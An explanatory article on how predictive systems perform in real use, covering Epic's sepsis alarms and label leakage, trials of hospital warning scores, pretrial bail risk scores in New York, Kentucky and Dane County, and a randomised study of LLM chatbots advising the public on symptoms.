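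risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), where *z* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

Each *x* is an entry in the record, such as the patient's age, a laboratory result or a drug order. Each *b* is a weight that Epic estimated from earlier patients at three healthcare organisations. The software reports a score from 0 to 100 and recalculates it every 15 or 20 minutes. An alert appears when the score reaches a threshold that the hospital sets. Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, chose 6, which is within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic suggested.

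To test such a model, researchers also need a rule for who had sepsis and when it began. A common rule, Sepsis-3, requires worsening organ function and a suspected infection. Researchers usually identify a suspected infection from hospital records showing that a doctor ordered antibiotics and a culture, a laboratory test for microbes. The answers used to score the model therefore depend partly on what doctors did.

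### Why most alarms were false

Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the first model. In 2021 Wong, Otles and colleagues at Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, which covered 38,455 hospitalisations. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them (6.6%), according to 2 Minute Medicine.

The alarm's AUC was 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. It flagged 33% of the patients with sepsis (its sensitivity) and did not flag 83% of the others (its specificity). Only 12% of its alarms were right. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a review, reports all these figures.

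The 12% follows from the other numbers. A third of the 2,552 patients with sepsis is about 840 correct alarms. The other 35,903 patients did not have sepsis, and the model wrongly flagged 17% of them, or about 6,100. So about 840 of 6,940 flagged patients had sepsis, or one in eight. In general, if *p* is the share of patients with the disease,

share of alarms that are right = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)).

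Researchers call this share the positive predictive value. It depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all patients who develop sepsis. An alarm that flags 33% of patients with sepsis and 17% of those without it roughly doubles the odds that a flagged patient has the disease. Because the odds were low before the alarm, they remain low after doubling. On a ward where 20% of patients developed sepsis, an alarm that flagged patients at these same rates would be right about a third of the time.

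Sensitivity and specificity also vary between hospitals. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals with more than 800,000 patient encounters. The model performed worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses, possibly because sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick people. A hospital with a higher base rate may therefore gain less than the formula suggests.

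Epic reported better figures for the model, but its test defined sepsis differently from the Michigan test. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which the researcher considered imprecise.

An alarm can be useful even if most of its alerts are false. Checking eight patients to find one case of sepsis could be worthwhile if each check takes a minute and doctors would otherwise have missed the case. The Michigan figures don't show whether doctors would have missed it.

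### Alarms that came after the doctors had acted

Kamran and colleagues studied 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine between 2018 and 2020, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, doctors had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria. The sepsis model they tested used antibiotics as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection. This is a form of label leakage, in which information about the answer gets into the data a model uses to predict it.

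The researchers took the highest score from each hospital stay, then repeated the test with only the scores from before certain events:

| Scores included | AUC | Share of alarms right |
|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% |
| Before the first blood culture order | 0.53 | 5.9% |
| Before any order suggesting that doctors suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 5% |

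*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reported the middle two AUCs as accuracy of 62% and 53%, but an AUC is not the percentage of predictions that are correct. Even in the first row, where the AUC is 0.87, 84% of the alarms were false.

The last row matters most to a hospital. About 4.9% of all patients had sepsis, so an alarm that was right 5% of the time gave staff almost no information. At that stage, the model flagged only one in five of the patients who went on to develop sepsis.

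Leakage probably does not explain the whole decline. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographic details and past visits, leaving out doctors' orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 before patients met the sepsis criteria to 0.51 before any sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, while the AUC of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. As a rough estimate, more than half of the drop for Epic's model may be because sepsis is harder to predict earlier and from less data.

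The method may also have lowered the last figure, which could explain why the AUC was slightly below 0.5. Patients with sepsis had often been in hospital only a few hours before doctors acted, whereas many of the others stayed for days and so had more scores. The highest of several hundred scores tends to exceed the highest of a dozen, even if the scores are random.

A live installation in Houston had a similar timing problem. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (2024), Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues examined 145,885 visits to two emergency departments in 2023. The alarm appeared in 7,183 of them. The patient had sepsis at some point in 31% of these visits, but it began within six hours after the alarm in only 7.6% of them. Among patients with both an alarm and sepsis, half of the alarms came after the sepsis had started.

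An Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had used the same model with different workflows and reported benefits for patients. This is possible, since even a late alarm might prompt a hesitant doctor to act or bring a nurse to the bedside. Testing for such benefits would require comparing how patients fare with and without the alarm.

### The second Epic model

Epic released version 2 of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the earlier ones, and a hospital can adjust it using data from its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covered 227,091 encounters at four health systems. Version 2's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1 at the same sites.

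Version 2 also did well on the test that version 1 had failed. Its AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test that doctors often order when they suspect sepsis). Correct alarms typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the doctors acted, depending on the site. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports a lower AUC of 0.75 for scores from before the first lactate order, so the model's advantage over doctors probably varies between hospitals.

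Most alarms were still false. With a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold ranged from a score of 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. A hospital that copied another's threshold could get far more alarms than it expected, or miss many more patients.

On Epic's advice, Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using version 2, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still used version 1.

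### Counting patients or predictions

Most of these figures count each hospital stay once, however many scores the model produced. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) analysed 31,951 hospitalisations in two ways. The hospitalisations were at three hospitals near Boston, where version 2 was running silently.

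The patient-level analysis used the highest score from the eight hours before sepsis began, or from the whole stay if the patient never developed it. The AUC was 0.86, with about six false alarms for each correct one. The prediction-level analysis checked each hour of a stay separately to see whether a recent high score was followed by sepsis in the next eight hours. The AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alarms for each correct one.

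A patient's score might be high on Monday, fall, and rise again on Thursday, two hours before sepsis begins. The patient-level analysis would count one correct alarm and ignore Monday. A nurse who checked the patient on Monday and found nothing wrong would remember a false alarm, and the prediction-level analysis would count it as one. A patient without sepsis whose score stays high all day counts as one error in the patient-level analysis but many in the prediction-level analysis.

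The result also depends on which hours are counted. Wong and colleagues also scored single predictions, and the AUC for sepsis in the next 12 hours was 0.75 to 0.85, well above 0.62. Tuttle and colleagues used Epic's general version of the model, without local adjustment, and started counting two hours after admission. They calculated an AUC for each hour of the stay and averaged them. This compares patients who have been in hospital for the same length of time, so the higher rate of sepsis soon after arrival doesn't raise the AUC. Their lower figure therefore comes from a stricter test of whether the model can pick out the right patient at a given moment.

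Hospitals often mute repeated alerts to reduce interruptions for staff. Wong and colleagues recommend this, but when Tuttle's team muted alarms for eight hours after each alert, the AUC fell to 0.53. An early false alarm could silence a later, correct one. Before muting repeated alerts, a hospital should check how many useful warnings it would lose.

### The TREWS study and its comparison group

The best-known evidence that a sepsis alarm helps patients comes from the Targeted Real-Time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University. Adams, Henry and colleagues (2022) studied 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. Mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the rest. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* gives the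 relative reduction as 18.7%. Together, the two figures imply about 14 deaths per 100 patients in the first group and 18 in the second.

Nobody assigned patients to these groups at random. How quickly staff answered an alert depended on the staff and the patient, and both could also affect survival. As Freethink points out, an overstretched team may be slow to confirm an alert and slow with everything else. Clinicians may confirm sepsis sooner when the symptoms are typical, and patients with unusual symptoms may be more likely to die even with prompt treatment. Staff may also respond fastest to the patients who look closest to death, which would bias the comparison in the other direction.

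The researchers adjusted for how sick the patients were and for other recorded differences, which makes the result more convincing, but they could not adjust for differences that nobody recorded. The study compares quick responses with slow ones, so it can suggest that responding quickly saves lives. A hospital deciding whether to buy the system needs to know how many of the patients would have received prompt treatment without an alarm, and even a perfect adjustment could not show that, because every patient in the comparison had an alert.

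*Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* has the same weakness. An alarm flagged 2,906 patients on general wards. Cardiac arrest occurred in 1.06% of those whom staff reassessed or treated within 24 hours and in 2.07% of the rest. Staff may not have responded to some alarms for reasons that also affected the patients' risk, such as a decision not to pursue aggressive treatment.

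### Randomised trials of hospital alarms

Randomised trials avoid this problem, and their results are mixed. Researchers at the University of Virginia tested a screen that shows the estimated risk of deterioration for patients on heart wards. Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues (2021) described the trial's plan in *Predictive Monitoring–Impact in Acute Care Cardiology Trial (PM-IMPACCT)*. The trial included 10,422 patients, and the researchers reportedly found no improvement in outcomes.

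A trial of that size could still miss a modest benefit. Suppose 5% of patients deteriorate under usual care and each group has about 5,200 patients. If the trial found no difference, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.8 to +0.8 percentage points. This would exclude a fall from 5% to 4%, but not one from 5% to 4.5%. Deaths are rarer, so the trial could miss a larger proportional reduction in them. The result is good evidence against a large benefit from displaying risk in this way, but weaker evidence about alarms that require someone to respond.

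*Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a systematic review, reports a trial in Thailand in which 68% of sepsis patients in the group with an alarm received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% under standard care. Faster treatment could plausibly save lives, but some of the additional antibiotics may have gone to patients who did not need them. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier research on Epic's first model that found no improvement even in the time to antibiotics.

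The strongest positive result comes from CONCERN, a general alarm for deterioration. Researchers randomised 74 hospital units, with about 60,000 admissions, to use it or not. NEJM Journal Watch reports that 0.55% of patients died in hospital in the units with the alarm and 0.95% in the others, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. Randomising whole units was sensible because a nurse who has learned from the alarm may treat every patient differently. But with only 74 units to randomise, chance differences between the two groups could have affected the raw death rates. The researchers estimated a 35.6% lower risk of death with the alarm, less than the 42% that the raw rates imply. This is still a very large effect for a score shown on a screen, and another trial should check it.

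CONCERN deliberately uses the kind of information that made Epic's first model look better than it was. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* explains that the score rises when nurses check a patient more often or at unusual times. A nurse may be worried before the patient's vital signs are clearly abnormal, and the score shows that worry to the rest of the team. If Kamran's method counted extra nursing checks as a sign that staff had recognised the problem, CONCERN might look poor too. Yet the score can help by telling a doctor what a nurse suspects, though it is of little use if the doctor already suspects the same thing. These cases are hard to separate in a test on stored records, which doesn't include the conversation between doctor and nurse.

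Researchers can sometimes estimate an effect without randomising anyone. Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024) did so at Stanford in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, using another Epic model, which predicts deterioration in general. Their method, regression discontinuity, compares patients just above the alert threshold with those just below it. The two groups are nearly alike, but only patients above the threshold trigger an alert, so a sudden difference in outcomes there probably comes from the response to the alert.

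The study covered 9,938 patients. The researchers estimated a fall of 10.4 percentage points in a combined outcome of calls to the emergency response team, transfers to intensive care and cardiac arrests. The estimate applies to patients near the threshold and may be wrong for those at much higher risk. Staff decide when to make calls and transfers, so these could fall because the alert changed how staff worked, even if patients were no healthier.

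### Predictions that change their own outcomes

An alarm that works can seem to lose accuracy once hospitals start using it, because when staff respond to an alert and prevent a patient from deteriorating, that alert counts as a false alarm in the records.

Acting on a prediction can also harm patients while making the algorithm look more accurate. Suppose an algorithm identifies 100 patients as unlikely to survive intensive care, and 60 of them would die even with it. Doctors trust the prediction and withhold intensive care, and 90 die. The algorithm's hit rate has risen from 60% to 90% because 30 people died who would have lived with treatment. *When Accurate Prediction Models Yield Harmful Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (van Amsterdam et al., 2025) shows mathematically that a model can harm patients in this way and still separate high-risk from low-risk patients well.

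They also conclude that a hospital should not be reassured when a treatment alarm stays perfectly calibrated after release, meaning that its predicted risks still match the actual rates. If 30% of the patients with a predicted risk of 30% fell ill before the hospital used the model, and 30% still do afterwards, acting on the prediction has not changed the overall rate in that group. If the alarm helps, fewer patients should deteriorate than it predicts.

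A sepsis alarm can change its own measured accuracy without affecting anyone's health. Ostermayer and colleagues note that the live alerts in Houston may have encouraged doctors to order cultures and antibiotics. Those orders are part of the definition of sepsis, so an alarm could cause a patient with failing organs but no infection to be recorded as a sepsis case, and the alarm would then count as correct.

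The comparison of Epic's two models has the same complication. Version 2 sent alerts while version 1 ran silently, so only version 2 could influence what staff did. Its alerts could prompt orders that made its predictions look right, but its correct warnings could also lead staff to prevent the predicted organ damage, which would make it look worse. Sepsis rates stayed close to earlier levels at all four health systems, which suggests that neither effect was large, although the two could have partly cancelled out.

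Retraining a model on data from its own use can make matters worse. In a hypothetical group of patients, 50% deteriorate without help and 20% deteriorate when an alarm brings help. The hospital sets the alarm to sound for anyone with a risk above 30%. If a developer retrains the model on data from this period, it will estimate the group's risk at 20%, and the alarm will stop sounding for them. The rate then returns to 50%, and the next retraining switches the alarm back on.

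Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) gave a general account of such loops in *Performative Prediction*. Let θ stand for a model's settings, and D(θ) for the distribution of cases that arises when people use that model. Its average error in use is then

performative risk(θ) = E[ loss(*Z*; θ) ], with *Z* drawn from D(θ),

where the loss measures how wrong the prediction is for a case *Z*. The settings affect both the predictions and the cases, whereas an ordinary test on stored data holds the cases fixed. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining settles down if the cases respond weakly enough to changes in the model and the loss function has a suitable shape. In the invented hospital the response is too abrupt, so the alarm keeps switching on and off. Even a model that settles down is only the best predictor of the data that its own use produces. It may not be the best model for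 patients, because the formula counts errors of prediction and not deaths.

A silent run avoids the loop but can't show whether acting on the scores would help. A randomised trial can, because it includes a group whose outcomes the alarm has not changed. Courts have a more severe version of the problem, since nobody can observe whether a detained person would have returned for trial. In hospitals, researchers can introduce an alarm in stages, in random order. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of this kind in South Korea, in which every hospital eventually gets the cardiac arrest alarm and those still waiting serve as the comparison.

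## Risk scores for bail decisions

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home until trial, and on what terms. The judge may accept a promise to return, demand money as security (bail), or, in many states, order detention. Defendants who can't pay bail stay in jail, although no court has convicted them. A judge can err by releasing someone who then misses court or commits a crime, or by jailing someone who would have done neither.

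A risk score uses facts such as age and criminal record to estimate how likely these failures are. Most scores in use are simple formulas. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses nine facts about age and criminal history to produce a score for missing court, a score for any new crime, and a yes-or-no flag for violent crime. More than 40 places had adopted the PSA, according to MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment*.

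The usual in silico test runs a score on the records of people whom judges released. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, cite a review of six pretrial scores with AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73, better than guessing but far from perfect. The records also show arrests rather than crimes, so they partly reflect where the police were looking.

### The New York simulation

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues asked what would happen if an algorithm chose whom to jail. They used records of 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Their algorithm combined many small decision trees. In their main results, "crime" means failing to appear in court.

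A simulated rule ranked defendants by predicted risk and jailed the riskiest. It could cut crime by up to 24.7% while jailing defendants at the same rate as the judges, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people while keeping crime the same. It could achieve either result while also reducing racial disparities.

The gains came from errors the judges made repeatedly. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain, judges gave too much weight to the current charge. They often released high-risk people charged with something minor, and treated low-risk people facing a serious charge as dangerous. When stricter judges jailed more people, they drew them from across the whole range of risk instead of choosing the next riskiest.

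Both figures assume that the algorithm's ranking settles the matter, whereas American courts use scores only as advice.

### What a jailed defendant would have done

When a judge jails a defendant before trial, no one can observe whether that person would have come to court if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the judge's decisions determine which cases have a known outcome. A sepsis alarm raises a different problem, since it can change the outcome it predicts.

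Suppose 100 defendants have identical records. A judge releases 80, and 12 of them miss court. If the other 20 would have behaved like those 80, then 15 would have missed court had the judge released all 100. But the judge may have jailed those 20 because of something at the hearing that no database contains, such as a threat or a confused story about where they live, so the number could be anywhere from 12 to 32.

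Let *X* be the recorded facts and let *Y* = 1 if the person would miss court if released. The records show P(*Y* = 1 | *X*, released), but the simulation also requires P(*Y* = 1 | *X*, jailed). The two are equal if judges use no relevant information beyond *X*, which is hard to believe.

Kleinberg and colleagues got partly round this because New York courts assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges were much more lenient than others. An invented example shows the method. A lenient and a strict judge each receive 1,000 similar defendants:

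| | Jailed | Released | Missed court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 100 | 900 | 135 |
| Strict judge | 200 | 800 | 112 |
| Lenient judge, then 100 more chosen by the algorithm | 200 | 800 | 90 |

To fill in the last row, the researchers start with the 900 people whom the lenient judge released. The algorithm ranks them and "jails" the 100 riskiest. Of those 100, 45 missed court, which leaves 90 missed court dates among the other 800. The strict judge jailed the same number of people and had 112 missed dates. The researchers can compare the two rows because the judges' defendants were alike on average. They don't have to guess what a jailed person would have done, because the records show what all 900 did.

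The method can only test jailing more people than a judge did, because nobody knows what the people the judge jailed would have done if released. In the example, a human chose the first 100 people to jail, so the comparison shows that the algorithm was better at choosing whom to add, not that it could replace the judge.

The headline figures depend on the wider claim because the simulated rule also frees some people whom judges had jailed. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated how these people would have behaved from the behaviour of released defendants with similar records. Even the most lenient judges jailed some kinds of defendant. The researchers tried a range of assumptions about how much hidden risk these defendants carried and still found gains, but no data can show which assumption is right. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) calls the lenient-judge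 method "heuristic" and instead works out formally what can be established from the assignment of cases to different judges.

Judges may also have been considering more than the risk the algorithm predicted. A judge might release a riskier defendant who would otherwise lose a job, and the simulation would count that as an error. The economist Ashesh Rambachan reanalysed the New York data with weaker assumptions about judges' aims and, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report, estimated that at least 20% of judges made systematic errors in predicting risk. Letting an algorithm decide the cases where those errors occurred improved the results. Whether letting it decide every case was also better depended on how one weighs jail against crime.

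### Kentucky's judges return to old habits

In 2011, Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a risk score in bail decisions. The law made release without money bail the default for low- and moderate-risk defendants, though judges could override it. Megan Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, studied more than a million criminal cases before and after the change.

Within months, the share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points (The Intercept, 2020). By the start of 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson told the outlet.

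The effect on jailing was smaller from the beginning. Stevenson found only a small rise in the share of defendants released before trial, probably because many of those who no longer had to pay would have found the money anyway. Missed court dates also rose. The simulation had predicted fewer people in jail with no more crime, but Kentucky jailed slightly fewer people and new crimes rose somewhat. These changes can't all be attributed to the score, because the comparison is over time and the same law made other changes to criminal justice.

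### Who overrode the scores, and for whom

In a brief on Kentucky and Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) stress that the effect of a risk score depends on how judges use it. Alex Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) found that Kentucky judges were more likely to reject the advice to release a moderate-risk defendant if the defendant was Black. Stevenson said in Criminal Legal News that judges took "moderate" to mean low risk for white defendants and higher risk for Black ones. Judges could therefore treat two people with the same score differently, and testing the score alone would not reveal this.

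Virginia gave its judges a risk score for sentencing. Stevenson and Doleac later found that judges' departures from the advice varied with defendants' age, marital status, employment and race, and that Black defendants tended to receive longer sentences. The score's influence on judges faded over time, as it had in Kentucky.

An override could still be wise if the judge has information that the algorithm lacks. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, tested this on bail decisions, again using the chance assignment of cases to judges. When overriding the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it would have, and most did no better than if they had randomly chosen which cases to override.

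The remaining judges did better than the algorithm. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, these judges were less likely to release people who were accused of violence against an adult or whose cases had aggravating circumstances. The weaker judges tended to jail people with an out-of-state address, which was a weak predictor of whether they would misbehave. The study included only 62 judges, so the successful group was about six people, too few to support firm conclusions about what makes a good override.

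### The randomised trial in Dane County

Dane County, Wisconsin, ran the first randomised trial of a risk score in real court decisions. At a first hearing, a court commissioner (the researchers say "judge") chooses between cash bail and a signature bond, a promise to return with no deposit. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the commissioner saw the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in about half of the cases, along with a recommendation based on its scores, which the commissioner could ignore. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai et al., 2020) explains that a clerk numbered cases in order of arrival, which made the assignment essentially random.

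*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 cases, about 40% of those enrolled. Commissioners' decisions matched the AI recommendation in 69.9% of cases when they did not see it and 75.5% when they did. The share of defendants who had to post cash was almost the same, at 25.2% without the recommendation and 25.6% with it.

The recommendations were harsher than the commissioners' own decisions, with cash bail recommended in more than a third of cases. Commissioners who saw the recommendations rejected 48% of those for cash bail but only 11% of those for a signature bond. Dane County's commissioners used their discretion to be more lenient than the advice, unlike Kentucky's judges, who had mostly used theirs to be stricter.

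To find out whether the decisions improved, the researchers had to deal with selective labels again. A commissioner errs by giving a signature bond to someone who then misbehaves, or by demanding cash from someone who would have behaved without it. Nobody can count the second kind of error directly, but

unnecessary cash bail = (everyone who would behave on a signature bond) − (those who got one and behaved).

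The first term on the right is unknown, but random assignment makes it the same in both groups, apart from chance variation. It cancels out when the researchers subtract one group's errors from the other's. They can therefore estimate the *difference* in errors without knowing the error rate in either group.

Commissioners made about as many mistakes with the risk score as without it, whether the researchers counted missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. Choosing the best cases in which to show the score would have lowered the rate of mistakes about new crime by only about one percentage point.

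The final report on the whole trial, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), reached similar conclusions. It found a modest shift in commissioners' decisions but no change in new crime, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

In the interim data, 18% of defendants missed court, so a fall of 24.7%, as in the New York simulation, would be 4.4 percentage points. The 40% figure implies about 4,700 cases. With that many, a result of exactly zero would have a 95% confidence interval from about −2.2 to +2.2 points. It would therefore rule out a fall as large as the one simulated in New York, but not a fall of one tenth, or 1.8 points.

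The same commissioners handled cases with and without the score, so they may have applied what they learned from it to every case, which could have hidden part of any effect. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses simulated judges and the Dane County data to examine how such design choices alter the measured effect. Randomising whole courts, as the CONCERN trial did with hospital units, would need many more courts.

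### The score or the way courts introduced it

Supporters of risk scores can reply that these courts never gave the scores a proper chance. Kentucky let judges set the advice aside and, according to Criminal Legal News, nobody oversaw how they used it. In Dane County the score may have mattered only when the commissioner was undecided, in which case it would have changed few results, however accurate it was. PBS Wisconsin describes a hearing in which prosecutors wanted $300 in cash from a man accused of attacking his fiancée. The commissioner called it "a close call" and followed the PSA's recommendation of a signature bond.

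Other places report better outcomes. Mecklenburg County in North Carolina adopted the PSA in 2014 along with new bail policies, and MDRC found that it released more defendants with no rise in missed court dates or new charges. The Center for Justice Innovation's *Less Jail, More Safety?* (2026) also reports favourably on reforms in New Orleans and in Lucas County, Ohio. But those reforms included treatment programmes and alternatives to jail as well as the score. Mecklenburg used a different risk score before the PSA, so its results can't show what a court without a score would gain by adopting the PSA. These cases are evidence that a county can safely jail fewer people, but they don't show how much the score contributed.

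The Dane County data count against one version of the reply, that the score would have worked if commissioners had followed it. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimated what would have happened if the recommendation had decided every case. Since no case was actually decided that way, they could calculate only a range, but even the favourable end had more unnecessary cash bail than the commissioners' own decisions. They then varied how bad they assumed unnecessary cash bail to be, from a hundredth to a hundred times as bad as releasing someone who misbehaves. The data did not clearly favour the recommendation alone under any of these assumptions.

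The trial does not refute the claim that the New York algorithm ranks defendants better than judges do. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022) explains that the PSA's scoring formula is the same everywhere, but local officials choose what to recommend at each level of risk. Dane County's table of recommendations may have been too strict for a formula that ranks people reasonably well. The New York algorithm was also a different and more complex model, and the simulation let it set the order in which people went to jail.

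A trial could separate these explanations by randomly assigning courts to one of four arrangements: no change, the score alone, a new release policy alone, or both. If jailing fell as much under the policy alone as under both, the score would have contributed little to the drop. If it fell much more under both, the weak results so far would seem to be due to poor implementation. Some of the courts with a score could also use a more lenient table and require a written reason for each override. If their officials followed the advice more often and still made as many mistakes, the score would more likely be the problem.

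## Chatbots advising the public on symptoms

About one in four American adults use AI tools for health advice, according to polling that Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) cite in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*. Some describe their symptoms to a general-purpose chatbot and ask what is wrong and whether they need a doctor.

The systems discussed so far take their input from a retinal camera, a medical record or a court file, and a professional reads the output. With a chatbot, the same untrained person writes the input and decides what to do with the answer. That person may leave out the most important symptom, or receive good advice and not follow it.

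### Ten invented illnesses

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of loss in a scenario study. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios in which someone falls ill in everyday life, and revised them until they agreed on the best course of action. The five options ranged from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the agreed answers, listed the conditions that might explain each case. The illnesses included a common cold, gallstones, pneumonia and bleeding around the brain (subarachnoid haemorrhage).

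The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Participants chose one of the five options and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Each group supplied 600 answers, with at most two from each person.

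The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, and searched the conversations for any relevant condition that the chatbot had mentioned:

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Chatbot mentions one to the user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
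| Model alone chooses the right care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| User chooses the right care | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. In conversations with users, they mentioned one about 69% of the time, and only about a third of users' final answers included one. The control group did better than all three chatbot groups. Its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13), which implies that it succeeded a little under half the time. It was also more likely to name the dangerous conditions that the doctors had marked as "red flags".

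The scoring may exaggerate the gap between models and people. An answer counted as correct if it included one condition on the doctors' list, and wrong guesses carried no penalty, so a longer answer was more likely to succeed. Participants named 1.33 conditions on average, and a model can easily name more. But the control group answered the same questions under the same rules, so the scoring is less likely to explain the chatbot users' poorer results.

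The choice of care matters more than the name of the illness, because someone can go to the right place without knowing what is wrong. The models' advantage over people was smaller on this choice than on naming the illness. On their own, the models chose correctly in 56.3% of cases on average, and the difference between Llama 3's score and its users' could be due to chance. Across all four groups, people chose correctly about 43% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. They tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was, with or without a chatbot.

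None of the chatbot groups differed significantly from the control group in choosing care. Each group gave 600 answers, so the confidence interval for each comparison extends about 5.6 percentage points either side of the observed difference. The study could therefore have missed a small benefit or harm. But it does rule out a gain of about 20 points, which GPT-4o's users would have made if they had done as well as GPT-4o did alone.

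### How the advice got lost

To find out what went wrong, Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information needed to identify the condition, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. One person with the gallstones scenario did not tell the chatbot where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Doctors are trained to ask for these details because patients may not know which ones matter.

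In another scenario, two users told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. Only one mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, which is a classic sign of bleeding around the brain. GPT-4o correctly advised that user to seek emergency care, but told the other to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues give this as an extreme case of inconsistent answers to similar messages. The mention of sudden onset gave the model some reason to answer differently, but it should have asked the other user how the headache began.

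The models also made mistakes that had little to do with missing information. Two gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the user supplied more details. Another recommended calling an incomplete American phone number and, in the same conversation, Australia's emergency number. Some users noticed that the conversation had gone wrong and corrected it. Thirty conversations are too few to show how common each kind of failure is.

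The second loss occurred between the chatbot's suggestions and the user's answer. Chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions that users then listed, 38.7% were correct, so users chose only slightly better than someone picking from the suggestions at random. Chatbots usually mentioned a relevant condition, but often with wrong ones, and users had little basis for telling them apart. One participant explained their choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident".

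### Exam questions and simulated users

Bean and colleagues then checked whether two cheaper tests would have predicted these results. The first used 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios, taken from MedQA, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. The models usually scored above 60%, roughly the human pass mark. Across 30 pairings of a model with a scenario, the exam score was higher than the share of users who chose the right care in 26, and higher than the share who named a relevant condition in all 30. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded.

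The exam scores were also largely uncorrelated with the users' results, so a high score on a topic did not mean that users would do well on it. Part of this may be noise, since there were only six questions on tinnitus and ten on subarachnoid haemorrhage. The study also compared mainly topics and included just three models, so it can't establish whether a model with a better overall exam score tends to be more helpful to its users, which a developer choosing between models would want to know.

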